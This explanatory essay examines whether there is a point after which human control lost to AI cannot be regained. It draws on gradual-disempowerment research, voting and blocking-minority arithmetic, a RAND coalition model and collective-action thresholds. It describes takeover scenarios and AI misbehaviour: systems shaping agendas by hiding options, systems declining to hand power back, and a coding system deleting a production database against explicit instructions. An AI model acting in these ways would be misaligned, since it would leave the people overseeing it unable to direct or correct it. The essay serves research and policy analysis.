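# Is there a level of human control below which it cannot be won back from AI?

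## What would it mean for a loss of human control to be irreversible?

Researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) usually use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that people cannot easily regain it. Most writing on the subject concerns a sudden loss, such as a single system escaping its developers. A smaller body of work concerns a gradual loss, in which companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another, each time for a decent reason, until people have little say in how things turn out. In principle, people could decide at any stage of a gradual loss that they have gone too far, and take back some control. The question is whether there is a stage after which they no longer can. Nobody has measured such a threshold for human control as a whole, and researchers do not agree on what it would mean for people to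 be unable to regain control.

### The share of control

A public office that decides disability benefit claims might first use an AI system to draft its letters. It might then have the system sort the claims by urgency, and later decide the easy ones while officials sign off on each. After that, officials might check only one decision in a hundred, and a few years later the system might also draft the guidelines they use for those checks. Each step slightly reduces the human share of control, meaning the fraction of influence over important outcomes that humans hold.

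PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan pilots of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), but fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching the agents off. Tight budgets also make human oversight harder to maintain. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture to that effect. These early steps could lead to what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls "passive" loss of control, in which competition and trust in the systems lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become so complex or opaque that nobody can oversee them in practice.

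How much control people have depends on more than the fraction of decisions they make themselves. Officials who check one claim in a hundred may still hold a good deal of control if the minister can quickly rewrite the rules and the office can quickly drop the system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that control exists at different levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. They also treat control as relative to whoever holds it, so any single figure for the human share can mislead. If a dozen people owned and directed every AI system in the world, humans counted as one party would have kept nearly all their control, although almost everyone alive would have lost theirs. On this definition, humans can also lose control without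 any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can stop people from achieving their goals.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the share could fall a very long way without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve human wants partly because people vote, buy and boycott, but mainly, on this view, because they have always needed human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them tolerably content. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, that need fades and institutions come under less pressure to serve people, while losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. In the milder possible outcome, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but hold a dwindling part of economic and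 political influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties between tribes than before but remain marginal within the states around them. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, for instance because AI-run activity outbids them for land and energy.

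The relative and absolute forms differ in how badly people fare. Whether people could regain control is a separate question, on which the thesis is less definite. Kulveit and colleagues say that the loss could be "effectively irreversible". They argue that even the worst regimes of the past depended on humans, which gave people some hold over them and brought the regimes down if they failed to support basic needs. This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, and they list the location of any thresholds or tipping points among the open research questions. Relative disempowerment may be harder to recover from, since growth could mask the shift in power and leave people with little reason to act while they still had the means.

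### Three strengths of "irreversible"

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how hard control must be to regain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits the term to cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to "no clear path to regaining control", and accepts that gradual, systemic change could lead to this. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that the code's wording (humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model") arguably covers a coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. Nobody had trouble regaining control after that incident.

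Even among the stricter definitions, "irreversible" can carry at least three different meanings.

In the strongest sense, a loss of control is irreversible if nothing humans could do would restore their influence. Human extinction is the clear case. Short of extinction, whether recovery is possible tends to depend on how well people have prepared. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and argues that security engineering can move a scenario from the impossible group to the costly one. His examples include hardware that will not run an autonomous system without cryptographic authorisation, and human-held physical controls for shutting down energy infrastructure.

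In a weaker sense, a loss of control is irreversible if recovery is possible but too slow or too costly to happen. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes this for public institutions. Once their capacity for independent judgement drops below a critical level, they could in theory rebuild it, but the money would have to come out of crisis response and out of AI systems that do the job faster, so no institution acting on its ordinary incentives would fund it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives an example of slow recovery, using a mathematical model of people who come to depend on AI for a skill. One parameter represents the capacity to relearn that remains when the skill is nearly gone. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.01 lengthens recovery from 28.0 to 77.8 time units, and the dependency then counts as "practically irreversible",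 although the skill does come back. Whether that term is justified depends on what happens to a society during the longer recovery, which the model doesn't cover.

Gruetzemacher also puts gradual disempowerment in the costly group, as an "accidental" loss of control, and recommends circuit breakers for such losses. These are automatic interventions like trading halts on a stock exchange. The analogy looks weak for gradual disempowerment, because a trading halt works because the traders are still there when it ends. The benefits office that switches its system off after fifteen years may have no caseworkers left, and Gruetzemacher's description of the scenario includes the loss of skills.

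In the remaining meaning, recovery by permission, humans could regain influence, perhaps quickly, but only if the AI systems or their owners agreed. Suppose the vendor holds the only usable copy of the benefits office's case files. The office can then take its decisions back as soon as the vendor hands over the files, but not before. On a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues describe a state whose AI-run security services can predict and prevent any protest, and which hands out the AI-generated wealth its citizens live on. Such a state might restore its citizens' influence out of goodwill, but they could not force it to.

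From here on, "irreversible" without a qualifier describes a loss of control where recovery is strictly impossible, or will not happen in practice because it would take too long or require too much sacrifice. This includes cases where humans could regain control only by permission and have no leverage, meaning nothing they could withhold to compel agreement. Thresholds are easier to reach under this standard than under strict impossibility, but they are harder to prove, because a claim about what people will not do in practice is partly a forecast of how hard they will try.

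### A low share and a lost one

It is tempting to picture the threshold as a number on a dial, with safety above it and doom below. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a reason for caution. They use two quantities where most discussions use one. The level of effective human agency at time *t*, written H(t), runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). It plays much the same role as the share of control. The other quantity is a probability. Let F be some hazardous process, such as runaway delegation. Then

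Q = P(humans avoid a permanent loss of agency | F),

so the probability of permanent loss, given F, is 1 − Q. A high Q is good news. H describes the state people are in, whereas Q is an estimate of how things will go from there, and Sienicki and Sienicki are explicit that a low value of either does not establish that an irreversible loss has happened. For that one needs an account of why the ways back are closed. They also decline to calibrate H: the interval from 0 to 1 says which direction is up and nothing more.

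H can be low while Q is high, or the other way round, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the AI system decides nearly everything at the benefits office, so H = 0.1. The office's Q might still be 0.95 if it owns its files, can leave its contract at ninety days' notice, and keeps a small staff who decide a few hundred claims a month by hand. A second office might have H = 0.6 and Q = 0.2 if officials still sign most decisions but the last people who understand the rules retire next year and nobody is training successors. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that people routinely delegate while keeping the means to revise objectives, rules and authority, and that the existential worry begins when those means are permanently gone.

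Measurements can easily blur this distinction. Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios on separate axes for severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which is similar to separating H from Q. From 130 works, they extracted 12 scenarios concrete enough to plot. But they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, because the literature gave too little detail to estimate persistence separately. Their graph therefore cannot show a severe loss that people could easily undo, or a mild one that would be hard to undo. They also left human disempowerment out of the study because its nature is uncertain.

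If two societies with the same share of control can have very different chances of recovery, no single percentage can be the irreversibility threshold for both. The threshold depends on a society's recovery capacity, meaning the skills, resources and ability to coordinate that it would use to regain control. A society with plenty of this capacity might recover from a share of 5 per cent, while one with little might be unable to recover from 40 per cent.

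### The point of no return

In the opposite case, people still hold nearly all formal control but have already lost. In the essay *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should plan around the point of no return rather than the day when AI systems visibly rule, which could come years later. He defines the point of no return as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

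He gives three scenarios. In one, a developer has built a superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people in every area, and it is still cut off from the world. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make its goals match human intentions. Other developers will soon build and release their own AGIs, and there is no time to talk them out of it. Only another unaligned AGI could oppose an unaligned one. Humans still run every government and company at that point, and could go on doing so for years while the systems gain power.

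Another scenario is closer to gradual disempowerment. Weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and their abilities improve faster than safety techniques do. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. A movement to do this might have succeeded earlier, when fewer people had a stake in the outcome. In the last scenario, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. People have lost the ability to coordinate before any large transfer of decisions to machines.

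Kokotajlo draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that, for existential risks in general, people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it". Ord's example is climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that the chance to prevent them can pass long before they arrive.

The scenarios show that the two dates can differ, but not that they will or by how much, because each one assumes that the situation is hopeless ("there isn't enough time to convince them"). The definition also depends on who "we" are. A few dozen researchers may run out of useful things to do while a government that can close data centres still has options. For human control as a whole, the relevant group is everyone who might join a recovery. Kokotajlo accepts that influence may decline over years with no single decisive day, and that this decline may have already begun.

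The threshold can also rise to the level of control people already have, as it does in the boxed AGI scenario. Their share of control has hardly changed, but they have run out of time and means for a recovery. A point of no return can therefore come from a falling share of control or a falling capacity to recover, and someone who watches only the share will miss the second.

### Where a threshold could come from

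Nothing so far explains why there should be a threshold rather than recovery getting steadily harder. Three quite different mechanisms could produce one.

Decision rules set the simplest kind of threshold. Suppose a council of 100 members needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes, to withdraw an AI system. If 34 members follow their AI advisers' recommendation to keep it, the system stays, even if the other 66 vote to withdraw it. Anyone can work out this threshold in advance from the rules, as long as the rules are still followed.

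Collective action outside the rules depends on numbers and leverage. A strike, for example, needs enough strikers and an employer who cannot do without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as AI alternatives appear, so the same number of people would achieve less each year. This kind of threshold is reached when even the largest group people could assemble is too small, or too easy to replace, to force a concession.

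A decline in human control can also feed itself. In Sahoo's account, each time an institution bypasses human judgement, that judgement gets weaker, which makes the next bypass more sensible. If the loss is faster than any repair, human control can keep falling even though nobody has decided that it should. A society might pass that point while its people could still reverse course by voting and striking. Finding the point would require knowing how fast skills and institutions decay and how fast people can rebuild them.

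## What do blocking minorities and supermajority rules show about losing control?

Suppose the 100-member council needs 67 votes for every decision, not only for withdrawing an AI system. Suppose also, for now, that the members who want to take control back from AI systems vote together and the rest vote as their AI advisers recommend.

If the members who want control back have at least 67 of the 100 votes, they can enact whatever they like. With 34 to 66 votes, they can't pass anything alone, but they can block the other side, which has at most 66 votes. They are then called a blocking minority, even if they hold more than half the votes. With 33 votes or fewer, they can neither enact nor block, because the other side has the 67 votes it needs.

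If a body has n votes and needs q of them to pass a decision, a group needs n − q + 1 votes to block one. The two thresholds add up to n + 1, so each vote added to the quota reduces the number needed to block by one. In a council with 100 votes, a quota of 51 means that 50 votes can block, so almost any group that can block can also enact. With a quota of 90, 11 votes are enough to block. If the council requires unanimity, a single member can block any decision.

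If people lose their votes one at a time, they lose the power to enact changes when they drop from 67 votes to 66, but they keep the power to block them until they drop from 34 to 33. From 66 votes down to 50, they still have at least half the votes but can't change anything. Sienicki and Sienicki count both the practical ability to challenge decisions and the ability to revise the arrangements that govern AI as parts of meaningful human agency. A group that can only block keeps some of its ability to challenge decisions but can no longer revise those arrangements.

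### Blocking minorities in law

Many constitutions and company laws create thresholds of this kind. Article V of the US Constitution requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. That is 38 of 50, so 13 states can stop one, and the 13 smallest have less than 5 per cent of the country's population. German company law requires three quarters of the share capital represented at the vote to change a company's articles, unless the articles set a different majority. A shareholder with more than 25 per cent therefore has a veto. A smaller stake may be enough, since only the capital represented counts. If the owners of 60 per cent of the shares turn up, just over 15 per cent of all shares can block a change.

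In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member states vote on laws. The Council's *Qualified majority* sets out two conditions for passing one: at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Any thirteen states can therefore block a law, whatever their population. A smaller group can block it only if it includes at least four states and has more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population but can't block a law unless another state joins them, even one as small as Malta, which has half a million people.

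The threshold also depends on who made the proposal. Under the treaty text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal documents, the required share of states rises from 55 to 72 per cent when the proposal comes from neither the European Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief. In a Council of 27, 20 states must then vote in favour, so eight can block the proposal instead of 13.

So a group's share of the votes or the population does not determine what it can do, even when everyone follows written rules. For example, three large countries with nearly half the population have less blocking power than four countries with a slightly larger share.

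### What happens if the council does nothing

For recovery, the threshold that matters depends on the default, meaning what happens if the council passes no decision at all.

Suppose the AI system stays in place until the council votes to withdraw it. The members who want it gone need 67 votes, so they can no longer remove it if they drop to 66. Their power to block doesn't help, because the system's supporters don't need to pass anything. Now suppose an expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends the system's authorisation every year unless 67 members vote to renew it. Thirty-four members can then end the delegation by voting no. The council and the quota are the same, but the point of no return now comes when opponents lose their 34th vote instead of their 67th.

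| What the rule provides | Votes needed to end the delegation |
|---|---|
| The system stays unless two thirds vote to withdraw it | 67 |
| The system stays unless a simple majority votes to withdraw it | 51 |
| The system goes unless a simple majority votes to renew it | 50 |
| The system goes unless two thirds vote to renew it | 34 |

The default shifts the threshold by one vote under simple majority rule and by 33 under the two-thirds rule. The default therefore matters much more in a legislature that protects its AI systems with a supermajority rule, perhaps because it wants stable policy, than in one that decides by simple majority.

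The default also determines which side benefits when members don't vote. Suppose 20 of the 100 stay at home and the quota is still 67 of the full membership, as the EU Council would count it. Opponents of a system that stays by default need 67 of the 80 members present, or 84 per cent, to withdraw it. If the system expires unless renewed, they need only 14 of the 80 to stop the renewal, since the supporters then have at most 66 votes. In a gradual loss of control many people may lose interest, and an expiry clause would make their absence count against delegation.

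One objection to expiry clauses is that they give the same power to any 34 members, even if those members have no complaint about the AI system and want something else in exchange for their votes. A hospital could lose a good diagnostic system because of a quarrel over the road budget. Councils might respond by renewing everything in one package, which would make it hard to refuse any single system.

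A more serious problem, at least for recovery, is that the default in the rules may differ from the default in practice. In the benefits office that no longer has any caseworkers, if the AI system's authorisation lapses on Friday, nobody decides claims on Monday. Thirty-four council members may dislike the system and have enough votes to end the delegation, but still vote to renew it every year because otherwise disabled people won't get paid. An expiry clause protects recovery only as long as the office can manage without the system for a while, and the clause doesn't by itself keep caseworkers on the payroll.

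### Changing the rules

So far this section has assumed that the rules stay fixed. But if the council can amend its rules with the same 67 votes, a bloc of that size can abolish the expiry clause, or raise the quota for withdrawing an AI system from 67 votes to 90. Eleven votes would then be enough to block a withdrawal, so the bloc could lose five sixths of its members and still protect the system. A governing party can use a supermajority in the same way in an ordinary parliament, as Hungary's did after it won two thirds of the seats in 2010.

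Removing a minority's power to block decisions can take much less than a supermajority. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed the support of two thirds of voters, so just over a third could block one. But a ballot proposition could change that rule with a simple majority. Proposition 39, which lowered the requirement to 55 per cent, passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote. The 46.6 per cent who voted against it could not save the two-thirds rule, though they were more than enough to block a school bond.

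Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this case to introduce the general question of which voting rules would survive a vote on themselves. They call such rules self-stable. A rule that requires s votes is self-stable if, for every other number s′, fewer than s voters would prefer s′ to s.

In their model, people choose the voting rule before they know how they will vote on the issue. Each voter knows only the probability, p, that they will want change rather than the status quo. Voters get a payoff of 1 if the vote goes their way and 0 if it doesn't, so they prefer the quota most likely to produce the result they want.

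One of their examples has ten voters. Four have p = 0.01, so they will almost certainly want to keep things as they are. The other six have p = 0.99. The six prefer a quota of 4 because four is the size of the smallest group in favour of change that each of them will more likely than not belong to. If exactly three people want change, they will nearly always come from the six, so each of the six has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If exactly four want change, that chance is close to two thirds. By similar reasoning, the four cautious voters prefer a quota of 8.

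Only quotas of 7 and 8 are self-stable in this society. At 5 or 6, the six can vote the quota down to 4. At 4, the cautious four can vote it back up. At 7 or 8, neither group has enough votes to move it in the direction it wants.

Suppose the "change" is the withdrawal of an AI system. Six of the ten voters are almost sure to want the system gone, but the only rules that last require more than six votes. A quota of 6 would let them withdraw it, but they would rather have a quota of 4. If they lower it to 4, the cautious four will have enough votes to raise it to 8, where it stays. Barberà and Jackson don't model how a society moves from one rule to another, and six voters who foresaw this would presumably leave the quota alone. Still, the example shows that a minority attached to the status quo can end up with a lasting veto without anyone breaking a rule.

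Some societies have no self-stable rule. In another of Barberà and Jackson's examples, with five voters, three would lower a quota of 3 to 2, and then the two most cautious voters would raise it again. Barberà and Jackson conclude that it is "dangerously simplistic" to use one rule both for ordinary business and for changing the rules. If the two rules can differ, a stable combination always exists. Simple majority for ordinary decisions with unanimity for changing that rule is stable in every society they consider, because there is always at least one voter who doesn't want the quota raised and at least one who doesn't want it lowered. The more familiar combination of a simple majority for laws and two thirds for amendments can be unstable.

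These results are only partly reassuring for human control. A strict amendment rule preserves whatever is already in place, whether that is an expiry clause or delegation that continues by default. The results also assume a fixed set of voters with fixed probabilities of wanting change. Gradual disempowerment would alter both, so a safeguard that was secure when people adopted it can become insecure. For instance, if all ten voters became equally likely to want change, the quotas of 7 and 8 would no longer be self-stable, and only a simple majority rule (5 or 6 votes out of 10) would be.

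### The RAND model

In the council, a single number shows how close people are to losing power, but in most organisations different groups can settle different decisions, and their membership changes over time. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Both work at RAND, a US policy research organisation, and their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

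The model centres on decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave the rest unable to decide. Game theorists who study voting use the same idea and have names for voters in different positions. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) defines a vetoer as a voter who belongs to every coalition that can win, a dictator as one who can win alone, and a null player as one who belongs to no minimal coalition, so that their vote never makes a difference.

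Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI erodes human agency and propose three metrics: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, in a hypothetical seven-person committee that runs a benefits office by simple majority, any four members can settle a question, so there are 35 minimal coalitions, and each member belongs to 20 of them.

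#### Human disenfranchisement

In this pathway, fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose the office cuts the committee from seven members to three because an AI system now does most of the preparation. Two votes out of three settle a question, so there are three minimal coalitions of two people each. The metrics for number and size have fallen sharply, but the composition metric hasn't changed because every coalition is still fully human. The four people who left have no power, while each remaining member has more than before, belonging to two of the three minimal coalitions instead of 20 of 35.

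If the office instead leaves the four seats empty and still requires four votes, the three remaining people can't decide anything, and the default applies. If the default is that the AI system's decisions stand, people have lost control of the office even though no AI system sits on the committee.

#### AI enfranchisement

In this case, AI systems join the groups that make decisions. Suppose the office replaces the seven members one by one with AI systems that each have a vote.

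| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

There are 35 minimal coalitions throughout, and each has four members. Only their composition changes, so anyone who tracked just their number and size would miss the whole process.

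The first AI seat removes 20 of the 35 all-human coalitions, the second removes ten, the third four and the fourth one. The fourth seat matters most, because after it people can't decide anything without an AI system's vote. Moon and Boudreaux hope that their metrics will help to detect when erosion speeds up, but in this committee the number of all-human coalitions falls more slowly as the critical seat approaches.

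The seats may also be hard to take back. Barberà and Jackson note that a later vote may not be able to reverse the admission of new members, since many bodies don't allow a vote to revoke membership.

#### AI agenda control

In the last pathway, all seven members are human and all vote, but an AI system prepares the options. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three pathways because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

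Suppose the committee could withdraw the AI system, keep it as it is, or keep it and pay caseworkers to redo some of the claims. Four members would most like to withdraw it, but would rather keep it as it is than pay for both the system and the caseworkers. The other three would most like to keep it as it is, and withdrawal is their last choice. With all three options on the list, withdrawal beats either alternative by four votes to three. If the AI system offers only the two options that keep it, all seven members vote to keep it as it is, and the minutes would record a unanimous decision even though four of them wanted to withdraw it.

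If members vote for what they prefer at each step, an agenda-setter may be able to choose the result by setting the order of the votes, without hiding anything. Say three members of a committee rank options X, Y and Z in that order, two rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by five votes to two, Y beats Z by five to two, and Z beats X by four to three. If the committee first votes on X and Y and then puts the winner against Z, Z wins. If it starts with Y and Z, X wins, and if it starts with X and Z, Y wins.

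Counting the committee's votes would not reveal the problem in either example, because there would still be 35 minimal coalitions of four people each. The metrics can register the first kind of agenda control if analysts count the AI system as an eighth player. A proposal passes only if the system lists it and four people vote for it, so every minimal coalition consists of the system and four people. This gives the system a veto, even though it has no vote. But analysts can count it this way only if they already know that it filters the options.

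### An endpoint or a threshold?

According to Moon and Boudreaux, the erosion of agency has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest that monitors can use this end state to measure how far a society still is from irreversibility.

On the standard definitions, however, such a state can exist without any loss of human control. If the rules require the seven people on the committee to agree unanimously, there is only one minimal coalition, the whole committee, and it decides everything. Humans can also lose all control without the committee reaching that state. With seven AI systems in the seats, all voting independently, there are still 35 minimal coalitions, as at the start, but no human has any say. So besides counting the coalitions, one has to look at who is in them, as the composition metric does, and at whether the AI systems act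 together. Four AI members that always vote the same way are in effect one player with four votes, so the committee reaches the end state when the fourth AI system arrives, with three people still in their seats.

Even if the end state does describe a full loss of control, it doesn't show how far before that point the irreversibility threshold lies. Moon and Boudreaux take the idea of a threshold from other theories, which suggest that the skills, institutions and political standing needed for a recovery may disappear once human decision-making has eroded far enough. Their model offers ways to measure the erosion, but it can't show how much erosion would make recovery impossible.

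In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons for thinking the loss would be permanent, and they support this reading. The AI systems would be in control and would have to decide to give power back. People would depend on them so much that they might lack the skills to take over even if they got the chance. And AI would be so embedded in decision-making that removing it would be very costly and complex.

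Of these obstacles to recovering control, only the need for the AI systems' consent depends on coalitions. If one coalition is decisive for all choices, it is also decisive for choices about the rules, so no vote can remove it without its consent. Lost skills and the difficulty of removing the systems are practical obstacles with no fixed connection to the number of seats. They can stop a recovery while people still fill every seat on the committee. For example, seven members who no longer know how to assess a claim may vote the AI system out in March and have to vote it back in by April. These obstacles can also be absent when AI systems hold all the seats, for instance if the office has kept its caseworkers and files and the minister can dissolve the committee. Moon and Boudreaux seem to recognise this, because they recommend that organisations assess their ability to restore human decision-making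 as well as monitor coalitions and set minimum levels of human participation.

In the interview, Boudreaux also describes another threshold, the point at which AI has shaped every option people see. That could come long before the end state. But it needn't be irreversible either, because a committee with its own competent staff could start drafting options again.

### How far the analogy goes

The council example assumed that everyone who wants to take back control votes together, but people disagree about AI, and some profit from it. If people hold all 100 votes, 67 per cent of them must agree to enact a withdrawal. If AI systems hold 20 of the votes and oppose withdrawal, 84 per cent of the people must agree, and if AI systems hold 30, 96 per cent must. A handful of shareholders or satisfied users could then prevent a recovery. People would therefore probably lose the practical ability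 to recover control well before their votes drop to 66. AI systems may also vote differently from one another, especially if they work for rival owners, which would make recovery easier than calculated here.

In most organisations AI systems have no votes, and people hand over most control without a vote. A company replaces its translators, a doctor starts to accept the suggested diagnosis, and a family lets an assistant choose its insurance. No quota exists for these changes, so nobody can calculate a threshold such as 34 or 67. The lesson about defaults applies better here. A software contract may renew automatically or expire, and a machine may carry on or stop when nobody confirms an instruction. The missing switch-off procedures that PYMNTS reported suggest that AI systems keep running by default in most US federal agencies, whether or not anybody chose that.

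Blocking power also protects less than it seems to. With 34 votes, people can stop the council from formally extending the AI system's authority, but they can't stop the system from getting better at its job or the officials from trusting it more, because neither needs a decision. People's actual influence could shrink for twenty years without any change in the rules.

A veto works only if somebody enforces it. If the EU Council declared a law adopted against a valid blocking minority, the EU's Court of Justice could annul it, and governments would generally accept the judgement. Now suppose the 34 council members refuse to renew the AI system and it keeps running anyway, because the department that should disconnect it relies on the same system, or because its owner ignores the vote. Their veto is valid under the rules but has no effect. What they can still achieve depends on how many people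 will act with them and whether those people can withhold anything the other side needs.

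## How many people, with how much leverage, does a recovery need?

If the 34 council members can't enforce their veto, they can call on the benefits office's remaining staff, local businesses and claimants to stop cooperating until somebody disconnects the AI system. Most people in the town may agree with them. But anyone who walks out alone risks losing their job and achieves nothing, so a lot of people will wait to see how many others join.

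### When people wait for each other

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) models this kind of waiting mathematically. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before that person joins too. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also applies the model to strikes, since it is risky to be one of only a few strikers. He expects untenured teachers, for instance, to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

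Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot ends with one person because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

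The same reasoning works for any crowd. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold, as a share of the crowd, is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the movement stops growing when F(r) = r. A crowd can have more than one such resting point. In the altered crowd, a riot of all 100 people would be stable too, because each of them would see 99 others. They just can't get there from a start of one.

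The jump can also occur when the thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter also tried crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close to the average, almost nobody is willing to act early. As they spread out, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. A group whose members differ more in their readiness to act can therefore achieve far more than one whose members are all moderately willing.

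So the same level of discontent can produce a recovery or nothing at all. A failed strike against the benefits office's system would not show that the town had passed the irreversibility threshold, because one slightly bolder person might have changed the result. Repeated attempts also improve the odds: if each had an independent 10 per cent chance of growing large, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one in ten did. A gradual loss of control might leave decades for such attempts, provided that a failed one doesn't frighten people out of trying again.

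The model is less encouraging if striking becomes riskier for everybody. If each person's threshold in the original crowd rises by just one, nobody starts. AI could raise thresholds simply by making strikers easier to replace. Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given, and his simplest version assumes that everyone can see everyone else. When he let friends count for more than strangers, the original crowd of 100 often ended with a single rioter.

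### Committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people who act without waiting for others it takes to change what a group does. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw what other pairs had chosen, but every group soon settled on one name.

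The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. Each of the five trials had one group with less than 25 per cent confederates and one with at least 25 per cent. In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with more, a majority adopted it, and where confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group, between 72 and 100 per cent of participants did. In one trial, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that did not.

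The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, so the tipping point in these groups lay between the two. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25 per cent as universal. In their model the figure depends on how many past encounters people remember when they choose a name, and other theoretical and observational work has suggested anything from 10 to 40 per cent. Centola also told Scientific American, in *The 25% Revolution*, that at 24 per cent "you don't see very much effect", and that people who can't tell how close they are to the tipping point tend to give up.

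Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar naming game played entirely by language models (*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 2025). Conventions emerged there too, and committed minorities could overturn them, though the size needed varied by model. A committed minority therefore needn't be human. Centola and colleagues already worried about governments planting paid commentators in online discussions. AI-run accounts could make up a quarter of a forum at much lower cost, and could push for or against a recovery.

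These experiments are relevant to the part of a recovery that involves changing a convention. Whether doctors think it acceptable to sign a diagnosis they haven't checked depends partly on what other doctors do, so if a quarter of them persistently refused, the rest might come to refuse too. But nobody in the naming game had any reason to defend the old name once others had dropped it. A company that makes its money from the diagnostic system would lose some of it if the convention changed, and could spend money to prevent that. If the company can keep the system running whatever the doctors think, winning them over isn't enough for a recovery.

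### The 3.5 per cent rule

The best-known figure for movements that do face an opponent is 3.5 per cent of the population, much lower than 25 per cent. It comes from data that political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan assembled on campaigns to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. The original data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and a campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full goal within a year of its peak, according to Commons Library, an online collection for activists. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed after at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part in a single peak event, usually a mass demonstration.

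In the United States, 3.5 per cent of the population would be about 12 million people. The "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump on 14 June 2025 were one of the largest protests in the country's history. Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, reports an estimate of 2 to 4.8 million participants, or roughly 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

The rule has at least one clear exception. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth reports that the movement in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 per cent. Chenoweth calls the figure a tendency rather than a law, and nobody in the original campaigns was aiming for it. An organiser who gets 3.5 per cent of the population onto the streets without the years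 of preparation that earlier movements needed may gain very little from reaching that number.

People may join a movement because they expect it to win, for example when ministers have begun to resign or soldiers look unwilling to shoot. If so, a large crowd is partly a sign that the government was already losing, and a crowd of the same size would achieve less against a secure government.

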